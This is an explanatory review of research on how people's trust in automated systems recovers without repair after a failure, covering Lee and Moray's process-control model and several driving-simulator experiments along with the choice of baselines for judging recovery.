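# How trust in automation recovers on its own after a failure, and when it does not

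## What it means for trust to recover without help

People tend to trust an automated system less after they see it fail. Trust recovery is the rise that may follow. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have looked for it in factory controllers, cars, robots, alarms and, lately, AI assistants. Much of the recent work is about what a machine could do to regain people's trust, such as apologising. That work does not cover what happens to trust when the system starts working again and nobody tries to repair it.

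Whether trust has recovered depends on what it is compared with and how it is measured, so the same person can count as recovered by one standard and not by another. Suppose a driver's lane-keeping system, which steers to hold the car between the road markings, swerves towards the next lane, and she grabs the wheel in time. The system then works perfectly for a month. She might now feel as sure of the car as she did the day before the swerve, or only as sure as she did on the day she bought it, when she had little confidence in it. Her trust could also be compared with that of a neighbour who owns the same model and has never seen it swerve, and who may have grown more confident over the same month. Another standard is how much confidence a car with this record deserves. Her words and behaviour may also differ, since she may say that she trusts the car while keeping both hands tight on the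 wheel.

### Trust, and what people do about it

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a 2025 study of online health consultations, still uses this definition almost unchanged.

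Trust in this sense is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they trust the system. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the system switched on, following its advice or not checking its work. Lee and See distinguish the two because reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

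Drivers comply with a collision warning when they brake at its sound, and rely on it when they stay at ease because it is silent. These two responses to an alarm can change separately, because false alarms give people a reason to ignore the sound and missed dangers give them a reason to doubt the silence.

Reliability is the share of occasions on which a machine performs correctly. For example, in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, Quinn (2018) had students choose taxi fares with the help of a program that failed on 40 of 200 trials, a reliability of 80 per cent.

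Disuse means not using a system that would have improved the result. A driver who switches off a lane-keeping system that steers worse than she does has made a sensible choice, so this is not disuse. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. The opposite error is misuse, which means depending on a system when it cannot do the job. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

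### Recovery and repair

In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) define trust repair more narrowly than everyday usage does, as an act by which an autonomous system tries to raise a person's trust after doing something that lowered it. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, list fifteen such acts, including apologies, denials, explanations, blaming somebody else and stating that no error occurred.

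Unaided recovery is a rise in trust or reliance after a failure that comes only from further experience of the system, with no apology, explanation, promise or retraining. In the model that de Visser and colleagues propose, it happens through passive calibration, in which a person predicts how a partner will perform, watches what happens and adjusts when the prediction turns out wrong. Active calibration begins when one partner suspects that the other has misjudged it and tries to correct the misjudgment. A driver who watches her car hold its lane day after day, and slowly stops expecting it to swerve, is going through passive calibration only.

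The line between aided and unaided recovery is not perfectly sharp. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that moves abruptly and apologises without giving a reason, but the driver can see that it was avoiding a pothole, so she supplies the explanation herself. Without the apology, she would have had no help from the car, yet she would still know far more about the failure than someone who was looking at a phone. Two people can therefore begin an unaided recovery with different knowledge of what went wrong.

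Unaided recovery also matters to people who care only about repair, because they can't tell whether an apology worked without knowing how far trust would have risen without it. Ewart de Visser, Richard Pak and Tyler Shaw included this baseline in a 2018 framework for trust repair. Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, describes their "baseline recovery" curve for a system that attempts no repair. Trust falls quickly right after the error, then climbs slowly in steps. Researchers could compare any repair strategy with this curve. The curve was theoretical, and Mishler noted that there was little evidence yet for such trajectories.

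Some of the evidence has since come from the control groups of repair experiments. *When Robots Say No* (2025) studied a robot that declined to help a human teammate, and found that people who received an explanation regained trust faster and more fully than people who received none. Those who received no explanation were the control group, and their results show how much trust recovers without help. Not every repair experiment has such a group. Quinn's taxi program either apologised for its failures or denied them, so the results can't show how trust would have changed if it had said nothing.

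### The standard experiment

Researchers usually let trust build while the system works well, introduce a failure, and then return the system to reliable operation, measuring trust along the way. In Mishler's thesis, for example, 122 undergraduates completed seven drives in a simulated car that steered and braked by itself while they kept their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals. Each drive contained about five possible hazards, such as a merging car or a pedestrian, and the car dealt with all of them in the first three drives.

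In the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane. For one group, the car steered round them. For another, it issued a take-over request, three beeps about six seconds before impact that signalled the driver to resume control. For the rest, it continued towards the roadworks without warning. Everyone then had three more drives in which the car made no errors, and nobody received an apology or an explanation. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after a practice run and after each drive, eight times in all.

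The first drives are free of failures so that participants build up trust that a failure can then reduce. Quinn scheduled no failures before the tenth trial for the same reason. The group whose car avoided the roadworks shows how trust changes over seven drives when nothing goes wrong.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a motorway simulator with a system that let them watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. In one of the drives, the car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, did so again some kilometres later, and otherwise drove reliably. Half the participants experienced the swerves early in that drive, which left time to observe what happened to their trust afterwards. A voice on the intercom asked "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times in roughly 15 minutes, including 10 and 90 seconds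 after each swerve, and participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

A single spoken question is cruder than Mishler's questionnaire and doesn't show why someone chose a 3, but it can detect a change that lasts only minutes, which a form at the end of a drive would miss. Ebinger and colleagues also recorded reliance by counting how often drivers switched the automation off and by using eye-tracking glasses to measure the share of time they spent looking at the video and at the driving. Other experimenters have people bet points or money on the system's next performance, so they lose something if their trust is misplaced. These measures do not necessarily change together after a failure, so researchers who report "recovery" should specify which of them recovered.

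Both driving experiments are limited by their method. Mishler's seven drives lasted about 40 minutes in total, much less than a month of commuting. Vulnerability is part of what trust means, but nobody can be hurt in a simulator. Ebinger and colleagues tried to make participants feel vulnerable in an earlier drive by telling them that half their pay depended on how well it went, though everyone received the full amount. They attached no such stake to the drive with the strong swerves.

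### Four baselines

Even with perfect measurements, researchers can tell whether trust has recovered only by comparing it with a baseline level. Studies use four different baselines.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that drivers in an experiment like Mishler's estimate after each drive how many of the next 100 hazards the car will handle without their help. Their average estimate is 60 after a short demonstration and 80 after three faultless drives. In the fourth drive the car fails to avoid an obstacle, and the average drops to 45. Over the next three drives, all faultless, it rises to 62, then 70, and stays at 70, so it seems to have levelled off. A comparison group, whose car avoids the obstacle, also averages 80 after three drives and finishes at 85. Across seven drives with five hazards each, the car that fails once handles 34 of 35 hazards, or 97 per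 cent.

| Baseline | Its level | Final answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with the system | 60 | 70 | Full recovery, with 10 points to spare |
| Just before the failure | 80 | 70 | Incomplete by 10 points |
| Group that saw no failure | 85 | 70 | Incomplete by 15 points |
| Level that the reliability warrants | 97 | 70 | Incomplete by 27 points, 17 of them already missing before the failure |

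Most people would take "back to where it was" to mean the level of trust just before the failure. In the example, drivers lost 35 points and regained 25, so the residual loss is the 10 points still missing once the curve has levelled off. This baseline requires measuring trust before the failure. Pak and Rovira point out that many repair studies have no such measurement because they compare strategies only after the repair. They advise researchers to measure trust before the repair and several times afterwards. The baseline also depends on when the failure happens. Trust grows with good experience, so it tends to be higher before a late failure. Ebinger and colleagues therefore expressed each drop as a percentage of the rating just before it. Differences in timing also partly explain why driving studies can seem to disagree about whether trust returns in full.

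Trust often returns more easily to its level at first contact than to its level just before the failure, because the first-contact level leaves out any trust people gained by using the system. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gives a real example of the split in the table. Average trust in a delivery robot was 65.3 after participants had read a short document about it, 76.5 after it completed a task and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then apologised with a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6. Trust had fully returned to its first-contact level but had regained only 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost after the failure, or 44 per cent. Because the robot apologised, this was not unaided recovery, but the same calculation applies when recovery is unaided.

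"First contact" can mean different things. The robot study measured trust before any hands-on use, while Mishler's first questionnaire followed a practice run in which the car had already driven itself for a minute and a half. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* notes that people often begin with fairly high trust, based on reputation and institutional safeguards, and that a violation can push trust below that starting level. Returning to the starting level may therefore be a demanding test of recovery for a well-known system.

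Comparison with a group that saw no failure gives the fairest estimate of how much the failure reduced trust, because it accounts for everything else that changes with practice. In the invented example, the comparison group gained another five points in the later drives, so drivers who returned to 80 would have regained their earlier level of trust but still been below that group. The weakness of this method is that it compares different people, so the groups must be alike to begin with. Mishler assigned participants at random and then checked that the groups did not differ in age, gender, driving experience or trust before the first drive.

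Unlike the other three, the level of trust that the system's reliability warrants depends on the machine's record, not on anyone's earlier feelings. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration". Trust above what the system can do is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust, which de Visser and colleagues call undertrust. By this standard, a full return to the earlier level of trust can be a mistake. If the car in the example could handle only 70 hazards in 100, the drivers who settled at 70 would be exactly right, and their earlier 80 would have been too high.

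This is also the hardest baseline to apply. The invented question asked for a number of hazards, so its answers can be compared directly with the car's record. A rating of 5 out of 7 on "How much do you trust the system?" doesn't correspond to any particular reliability, so researchers need a further argument to call it too low. The baseline also assumes that each level of reliability has one proper level of trust, whether reliability rose or fell to reach it. People's settled trust may instead depend on the direction of that change, a pattern known as hysteresis.

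## The recovery curve and the process-control experiments that first drew it

In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray collected a long series of trust ratings before and after a failure. Their participants operated a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In real plants, automatic controllers were taking over manual work, and operators increasingly had to decide when to use them.

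### Sixty ratings

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment's design. Each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run any of them by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Participants completed 10 training trials and then 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. Lee later gave the interval between observations as six minutes, so the 60 ratings cover about six hours of work.

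On trials 26 and 40, Lee and Moray introduced faults that made a pump respond inaccurately to its setting, with an average error of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, on which the published paper is based, distinguishes transient faults from continuous ones, which persist. The fault on trial 26 was most likely the transient one, because the pump worked again afterwards and could fail again on trial 40.

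Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell a lot after each fault. Both the drop and the recovery took time. The dissertation reports that both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials, so an operator's rating after a good trial still reflected the bad one before it.

How far trust recovered is less clear. Lee and See (the same John Lee) write that trust declines and then recovers after a temporary failure. Elsewhere in their review, they cite the 1992 experiment for the observation that trust "fails to recover fully" when the automation becomes more reliable. Both statements can be true if trust returned most of the way to its level before the fault and then stopped rising. Lee and See suggest that one reason for the incomplete recovery may be that operators who switch a pump to manual can no longer see how its automatic controller would perform.

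### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted the ratings with a time-series model, an equation that predicts the next value in a series from earlier values and outside events. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its coefficients, in a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed:

Trust(t) = 0.570 × Trust(t−1)
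− 0.740 × Fault(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 × Fault(t−1)
+ 0.062 × Performance(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 × Performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the general form of the model, which also includes a random term for variation the other terms don't explain.

The first term carries over 57 per cent of the previous rating. Fault(t) is a code for the size of the pump error, from 1 for 15 per cent up to 4 for 35 per cent, and is zero when the pump works properly. Each step lowers trust by 0.740 points in the trial where the fault occurs. Performance(t) is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best it could do, and each percentage point adds 0.062. The smallest fault therefore lowers trust as much as a 12-point fall in performance, even if the operator keeps the plant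 performing as well as before.

That separate penalty fits another of the 1992 findings, which came from asking participants to rate different aspects of their trust. According to Lee and See, a fault most affected ratings of process, meaning how the automation works, while changes in the plant's performance showed up more in ratings of what the automation achieves. Operators can evidently trust a controller less even when they have managed to correct its errors.

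The two remaining terms reverse part of these effects one trial later. On the trial after a fault, trust regains 0.740 × 0.400, or 0.296 points, for each step of the code. Similarly, trust loses a small part of what it gained from good performance. Some of the initial drop after a fault is plausibly a reaction to the fault itself, which fades once the fault is over.

The model includes ratings and events from no earlier than the previous trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that this limit was an empirical result, because adding ratings and events from two or three trials earlier did not improve the fit. An older failure could still affect trust, but only through its remaining effect on the latest rating.

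### How fast the equation brings trust back

Once the fault is over and performance is steady, each trial closes 43 per cent of the remaining gap between trust and the higher level at which it will settle. Trust closes half the gap in about 1.2 trials and 90 per cent in about four, or roughly 25 minutes at six minutes per trial. The recovery curve is therefore exponential, steepest at the start and flatter as trust approaches its final level.

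The table applies the equation to the largest fault, code 4, in a plant that keeps performing at 75 per cent. Holding performance constant isolates the effect of the fault. In practice, a fault would usually lower performance too, so trust would fall further.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Fault appears | 5.6 | 5.6 |
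| One trial later | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Two trials later | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Three trials later | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Final level | 8.5 | 4.4 |

A fault that lasts one trial lowers trust by three points, and trust regains five-sixths of that loss by the next trial. This first recovery is larger than 43 per cent because the 0.296 term adds to the ordinary recovery. After that, only the 43 per cent rule applies. If the fault continues, most of the drop in trust comes immediately, but trust keeps falling for several trials.

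In Lee and Moray's equation, trust always recovers completely. Once the fault has passed and performance is back to normal, trust moves toward a level that depends only on performance. Because the model assumes full recovery, it can't be evidence that trust returns to its level before the failure. If operators' ratings settled a little lower after the fault, the permanent loss would appear in a model of this kind as unexplained variation or unusually slow recovery.

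Raeth and Reising encountered this limit when they adapted the equation to fighter pilots. To model their belief that trust recovers less fully in dangerous conditions, they had to add a ceiling on recovery that drops as danger, past faults and poor performance accumulate. They call the link with danger a conjecture, partly supported by Victor Riley's experiments. Their simulated pilots aren't further evidence for the link because the model assumes it.

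The coefficients should also be applied cautiously outside the plant that produced them. With performance at 100 per cent and no faults, the equation has trust settling at 11.4 on a 10-point scale. The fault code treats a step from 15 to 20 per cent as equal to one from 20 to 30, and each code stands for an error that, as Moray explained, varied randomly around its average. It is unclear whether trust recovers with time or with the number of good trials, because every trial in this experiment took six minutes. Raeth and Reising updated their pilots' trust every 12 seconds, and acknowledge that the results would be more accurate at the original interval. For a driver who uses lane-keeping twice a day, a recovery rate of 43 per cent per trial could mean that most of the lost trust returns in two days, or it could give no particular recovery time.

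### Faults that pass and faults that stay

Lee and See give a software bug as an example of a lasting failure and a maintenance problem that gets repaired as an example of a passing one. After a passing failure, trust can recover if the machine performs well. When the fault persists, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. They may then regain some trust even without a repair.

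The 1992 equation allows for this, but only indirectly. The fault terms keep lowering trust for as long as the pump malfunctions. But if operators learn to compensate, the plant performs better, and under the equation's coefficients each lasting gain of nine percentage points in performance eventually adds about one point of trust. An operator whose trust had fallen to 4.4 in the table could never get back to 8.5 this way, because performance would have to rise 36 points from 75 percent.

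Experiments by Bonnie Muir and Moray suggest that the size of a continuing fault matters less than the equation implies. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), they again used a simulated pasteurisation plant, and varied how accurately the pumps responded and how accurately the display showed what they were doing. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust. But according to Lee and See's summary of the results, a small error that varied unpredictably lowered it more than a large constant one. Operators could learn to correct for a pump that was always wrong by the same amount, and their trust in it grew.

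Any account of unaided recovery therefore has to include predictability. If two machines are equally reliable but only one fails in a pattern, people's chances of regaining trust in them can differ. The 1992 equation has no term for predictability because its fault code records only the average size of the error.

Distrust also stayed fairly local. Muir and Moray found that it could spread between functions of the same component, but not to an independent component. In the 1992 experiment, a fault in one controller likewise did not reduce trust in other controllers that worked separately. An operator could therefore lose confidence in a pump and still trust the heater. A questionnaire about the plant as a whole might show a modest drop and a quick recovery while trust in the faulty pump was still low.

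In 1994, Lee and Moray published a further study of the plant, focusing on when operators used the automatic controllers. Use depended on the difference between operators' trust in the controllers and their self-confidence, meaning their confidence in running the equipment by hand. Lee and Moray's second equation predicted the share of automatic control from this difference, the share in the previous trial and each operator's constant leaning for or against automation. According to Lee's dissertation, it explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. These figures apply to the equation for use, not to the trust equation.

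The dissertation also reports that the same kind of model described operators' behaviour under different fault conditions, and that their personal leanings matched their general attitudes to automation. Lee and See report that, in the 1994 study, some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changed relatively little. An average recovery curve can hide such differences. If trust returns to 80 on a 100-point scale for half the operators and remains at 50 for the other half, the average is 65, even though no operator's trust is at that level.

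Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared trust in machines with trust in people. Their participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but was in fact the same controller. In both cases, trust developed in a similar way and dropped quickly when the pump's performance declined. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over the pump when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. With a supposed human partner, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. The experiments give good reason to expect a similar fall in trust after a decline in performance, whether a machine or a person seems to be in charge, but they provide little evidence about how complete the recovery would be.

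### The replications

Muir and Moray's study had also tested Muir's expectation that trust in a machine begins with predictability, which is how well a person can anticipate what it will do. Dependability, or the consistency of its behaviour, would come next, and faith, a general judgment that one can rely on it, would come last. The 1996 results suggested the reverse order, with faith mattering most at the beginning.

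Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with a newly programmed plant and 12 male students, and later ran another version with engineering students only. Participants rated predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust at several stages, from their first contact with the automatic pump to the end of the experiment. Of the first three ratings, dependability was generally the best predictor of overall trust from the beginning onwards, and Lee found no progression from faith to predictability.

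Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reached the same conclusion in two experiments. The original participants had been engineering students, so the second experiment recruited engineering students too, but the discrepancy remained. Jieun Lee, Yusuke Yamani and Makoto Itoh worked on both sets of replications, so the two sets are not independent, and no other laboratory has yet settled the question. Still, Muir and Moray's order of faith, dependability and predictability now looks doubtful.

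FORRT, a project that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one replication of Muir and Moray's study and records its outcome as "failed". That label could mislead readers interested in recovery, because the clearest failure concerns the order of the stages. Jieun Lee found, as Muir and Moray had, that trust increased as people used the machine, fell after a fault and could recover with further error-free experience.

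Lee's process-control experiments weaken two other claims by Muir and Moray. They had found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust and that the kind of error mattered, but in Lee's experiments the occurrence and type of failure had relatively small effects. They had also reported that, with some exceptions, trust changed very little with experience, whereas Lee found that it grew. It is still reasonable to think that unpredictable errors are especially damaging, since people can't plan around them, but the evidence from pasteurisation plants is now mixed.

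The participants in the first replication also ran the pumps automatically more often than by hand, while Muir and Moray's operators had preferred manual control. The new software, the different students or 25 years of living with computers could explain the change. It bears on Lee and See's explanation for incomplete recovery, because people who leave the controller on can see that it has started working again. A result from operators who tended to take over may therefore not apply to people who don't.

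### Slow recovery or residual loss?

Lee and Moray's equation belongs to a simple family of recovery curves. After a failure, each use of the system closes a fixed share of the gap between current trust and a final level:

Trust after n uses = final level − (final level − trust just after the failure) × (1 − share closed per use)ⁿ

In the 1992 equation, the share is 43 per cent once the extra effect of the first trial is over. The final level of trust is a separate quantity and may differ from the level just before the failure. If it is lower, the difference is a residual loss.

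Suppose that a failure lowers average trust in two groups from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale. In the first group, each later use of the automation closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap to a final level of 80, so trust eventually returns to its level just before the failure. In the second group, each use closes 30.5 per cent of the remaining gap to a final level of 72, so trust levels off sooner, but 8 points below where it was just before the failure.

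| Uses since the failure | Slow but complete (20% towards 80) | Fast but incomplete (30.5% towards 72) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| 4 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 70.2 | 68.4 |
| 10 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 72.0 |

The two groups' trust ratings stay within a point of each other for the first three uses and are practically identical after the third, at 65. After ten uses they are about 77 and 71. Mishler's drivers had three drives after the failure, which is where the curves in this example cross. An experimenter who stopped there could reasonably report that trust was recovering but was still 15 points below its level before the failure. The ratings could not show whether trust would regain those 15 points.

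Fitting a curve to the ratings does not solve the problem. Three evenly spaced ratings are just enough to determine a curve of this type, and the first group's ratings of 56, 60.8 and 64.64 correctly give a final level of 80. But if the last rating is half a point too low, the calculated final level drops to 72, and if it is half a point too high, the level rises to 106, which is off the scale. Averages from a few dozen people can easily be wrong by more than half a point.

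A comparison group that never sees a failure doesn't help with this either, because its ratings also stop after three uses.

Researchers can distinguish slow recovery from residual loss only by continuing to measure trust after the failure. The 1992 experiment did this better than many later ones, with 13 trials between its two faults. If each trial closed 43 per cent of the remaining gap, less than a thousandth of the original gap would be left after those trials, so any clear shortfall on trial 39 would be hard to attribute to slow recovery. At 20 per cent per use, trust in the example needs 16 uses to come within a point of its final level. Researchers don't know the speed of recovery in advance, and three or four uses after the failure are too few to tell slow recovery from residual loss.

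## Does trust return to its earlier level? Evidence from automated driving

Experiments in driving simulators disagree on whether trust returns to its earlier level. Ebinger and colleagues report that drivers' trust recovered fully within a single drive after the car had twice swerved out of its lane. Mishler found that trust rose again after the car failed to deal with roadworks, but not to its earlier level. Both experiments measured unaided recovery. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers asked and which baseline they used, and less from how people respond to a failing car.

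### Two experiments, two answers

In Ebinger and colleagues' study, trust ratings fell by an average of 31 per cent among the 20 drivers who experienced the swerves early in the drive and 35 per cent among the 20 who experienced them late, a difference that could easily be chance. The standard deviation in the early group was 27 percentage points, so some drivers probably lost almost no trust while others lost more than half.

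The recovery curve comes from the early group, whose car swerved about two and four minutes into the drive and then drove reliably for roughly ten minutes. Trust was higher ten seconds after the second swerve ended than it had been between the two swerves, so the second swerve seems to have done little further damage. Trust kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek had predicted that trust would fall quickly and recover more slowly. They reasoned that a driver has a mental model of what the car does and why, and that a swerve contradicts this model at once. Before trust can grow again, the driver has to see the car working and revise the model to include the failure. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure anyone's mental model. Trust would follow the same pattern if drivers just wanted to see a few more minutes of good driving.

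Drivers' gaze followed a slightly different pattern from their trust ratings. Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the 20 drivers showed that they watched the road more when the swerves began and returned to their videos when the swerves ended. By the end of the drive, they divided their attention much as they had at the start. The researchers had expected the extra watchfulness to fade slowly, as distrust did, but it fell as quickly as it had risen. However, they measured it in one-minute blocks, which could hide a gradual decline, and they leave open whether attention recovers faster than trust.

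Trust rose over the first three drives in Mishler's experiment. In the fourth, it fell both in the group whose car asked them to take over and in the group whose car headed for the roadworks without warning. That drive ended straight after the hazard, so drivers filled in the questionnaire before seeing the car perform well again. Their trust rose in the fifth drive and changed little afterwards. It returned to the level measured after the practice run, but not to the level just before the failure, and it stayed below that of the group whose car had steered round the roadworks. Mishler and Jing Chen, who directed the thesis, published the experiment as a journal article in 2023.

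Drives five to seven were the same for everyone, but people whose car had failed without warning also rated them as more difficult than people whose car had never failed did. At the end of the session, they rated the automation as less useful.

| | Ebinger and colleagues | Mishler |
|---|---|---|
| People whose recovery the researchers followed | 20 | 84 |
| Failure | Two swerves into the next lane | One obstacle, with or without a warning |
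| Faultless driving just before it | About 2 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Faultless driving afterwards | About 10 minutes | 15 to 18 minutes |
| What people rated | Trust "at the moment" | The system over all drives so far |
| Group that saw no failure | None for the whole drive | 38 people |
| Reported result | Full recovery | Return to the first level only |

### Time and crashes explain little

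Mishler's drivers ended with less trust than before the failure, even though they had more faultless driving after it than Ebinger and colleagues' drivers did. Too little driving time therefore can't explain why Mishler's drivers recovered less.

Mishler's study was too short to distinguish a slow recovery from a lasting loss of trust, since it included only three ratings. Average trust was similar over the last two drives, which hints at a lasting loss, but two drives are too few to establish a plateau.

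Crashing seems a better explanation, since people who had just crashed might naturally stay wary for longer. When the car gave no warning, only 16 of 42 people (38 per cent) avoided hitting the roadworks. Ebinger's drivers only had to deal with a swerve that ended after 20 seconds.

Mishler's data count against crashes as the reason trust stayed low. Of the 42 people who received a take-over request, 41 avoided the crash. If crashes had kept trust down, this group's trust should have recovered much better than that of the group that got no warning. But the two groups' trust did not differ reliably, either just after the hazard or over the following drives, and Mishler merged them to study the recovery. The unwarned group did report somewhat lower trust right after the hazard, and a further test could not establish that the two groups were equal. Mishler also did not report trust separately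 for those who crashed and those who did not. A crash may well deepen the initial drop, but trust fell short of its earlier level even in the group where almost nobody crashed.

### The question people answered

Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers how much they trusted the system at that moment. Mishler told participants to rate the automated driving system based on all the drives together. People following Mishler's instruction would probably still rate the system lower because of the failure, even after they had stopped worrying about it.

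To see how large this effect could be, suppose a driver privately rates every good drive 6 and the drive with the failure 2, and answers each questionnaire with the average of those ratings so far.

| After drive | Rating of that drive alone | Average of all drives so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 4 (failure) | 2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.4 |

This driver's view of the latest drive recovers completely and at once, but the questionnaire would still show a drop, a slow rise and a shortfall at the end, much as Mishler reported. The average would take 40 drives to come within a tenth of a point of 6. Nobody knows whether the students averaged their ratings this way, and people asked for an overall judgment may still give most weight to what happened last. Even so, part of the residual loss in this experiment could have arisen because participants followed the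 instructions.

The question about the present moment has the opposite weakness, because a driver on a calm stretch of motorway may trust the car for now and still expect it to swerve again next week. A driver who answers 6 over the intercom may therefore mean only that the car is driving well at the moment, which is less than most people mean by recovered trust.

The number of questions also differed. Mishler's questionnaire had two dozen items, on topics including reliability, competence, faith and personal attachment to the system. Some of these may recover more slowly than others, or may never have risen much. Both studies used seven-point scales, so the range of possible answers does not explain the different results.

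### The level they had to regain

The two experiments also used different baselines for recovery. Ebinger and colleagues compared the last rating of the drive with the first, which drivers gave within about two minutes of setting off. The drivers had already completed two other drives, but the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the automation, so that they would think of the drives separately. If this worked, the first rating, given before the swerves, measured trust in a system that the driver had barely used.

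That makes it close to a first-contact baseline. Mishler's drivers also recovered by this measure, so in both studies trust returned to about its early level. Only Mishler measured whether trust also returned to the higher level that people reach after a longer run of good drives, and it did not.

The instruction about new versions may not have worked completely. In the drive before the swerves, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car kept drifting towards the lane markings. Average trust in that drive was 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the sunny drive before it. If some of that wariness carried over, drivers began the next drive with unusually low trust, a level that would have been easier to return to after the swerves.

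A group that saw no failure can show how trust would have changed without one. In Mishler's experiment, such a group's trust levelled off after the early drives, so comparing against it leads to much the same conclusion as comparing against the drivers' own trust just before the failure. Ebinger and colleagues had no group that completed the third drive without swerves. Their late group drove without a failure for about the first ten minutes and could have served as a comparison for that long, but the published analysis compares the two groups only on how far trust dropped. If trust would have kept growing in a car that never swerved, drivers who returned to their first rating still trusted the car less than they would have without the swerves.

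Neither conclusion is statistically secure. "Fully recovered" depends on 20 people's first and last ratings, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. If the change between those two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across drivers, the researchers would miss a true average shortfall of half a point more often than they would find it. Mishler had more people, but compared the groups over the last four drives together, including the one with the failure. A wide gap in that drive could produce a clear overall difference even if the groups were nearly equal by the seventh. The thesis reports no separate test of the last drive against the third.

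The question asked and the baseline used therefore remain the best explanations, although no experiment has varied them while keeping the failure the same. A researcher could easily do this by asking the same drivers both questions after every drive.

### Does it help if the car works well first?

In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) suggest that results may also differ because of when the failure happens. In their explanation, a failure reduces trust lastingly if it comes before people have seen the car perform well, but only temporarily if it comes later.

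Sixty-one drivers took a 35-minute motorway drive in a simulator. For about half, the lane markings disappeared one minute into the drive, and the car zigzagged for 350 metres, drifting up to 1.2 metres sideways. The others had an uneventful start and met the same problem near the end. In between, everyone saw the car correctly handle roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer crossing the road.

Drivers who met the zigzag early trusted the car more at their next rating, six minutes later, but their trust then stopped rising, even though the car handled all three situations well. Drivers who met it late kept gaining trust until that failure. Among drivers whose cabin display correctly reported what the car was detecting, the late group's ratings averaged about eight points higher on a 100-point scale, so the effect of an early failure was fairly small. When the display gave false alarms and missed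 real events, the researchers found no such difference.

Here too, whether trust recovered depends on the baseline. The researchers also gave drivers a trust questionnaire before and after the session, and split them into eight subgroups by initial trust, timing of the failure and quality of the display. Average trust was higher at the end than at the beginning in all eight. Drivers whose car zigzagged in the first minute finished with more trust than they started with, but probably less than they would have had if the car had started well.

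Manchon and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier German simulator experiment, in which a malfunction halfway through the drive lowered trust for only a few minutes. The 31 participants in that experiment rated their trust after each of seven automatic overtaking manoeuvres. Before the fourth rating, one group's car reported a fault, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder. Average trust in this group fell from 5.7 out of 7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre, and finished at 6.0. The group with no malfunction finished at 5.7.

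This is the clearest case of full recovery in the driving experiments, because trust returned both to its level just before the failure and to that of a group that saw no failure. In a second experiment with the same simulator, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 after the malfunction and was back at about 5.6 at the next rating. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so a lasting loss of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

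The malfunction was also mild. It reduced drivers' trust by about a tenth, compared with a third for the swerves into the next lane. A car that detects its own fault and stops safely also gives people some reason to trust it. In the second experiment, some drivers learned beforehand what could cause such a fault and practised the emergency stop, and their trust did not fall significantly. Because these drivers had help, the result doesn't count as unaided recovery, but it suggests that much of the ordinary drop comes from surprise.

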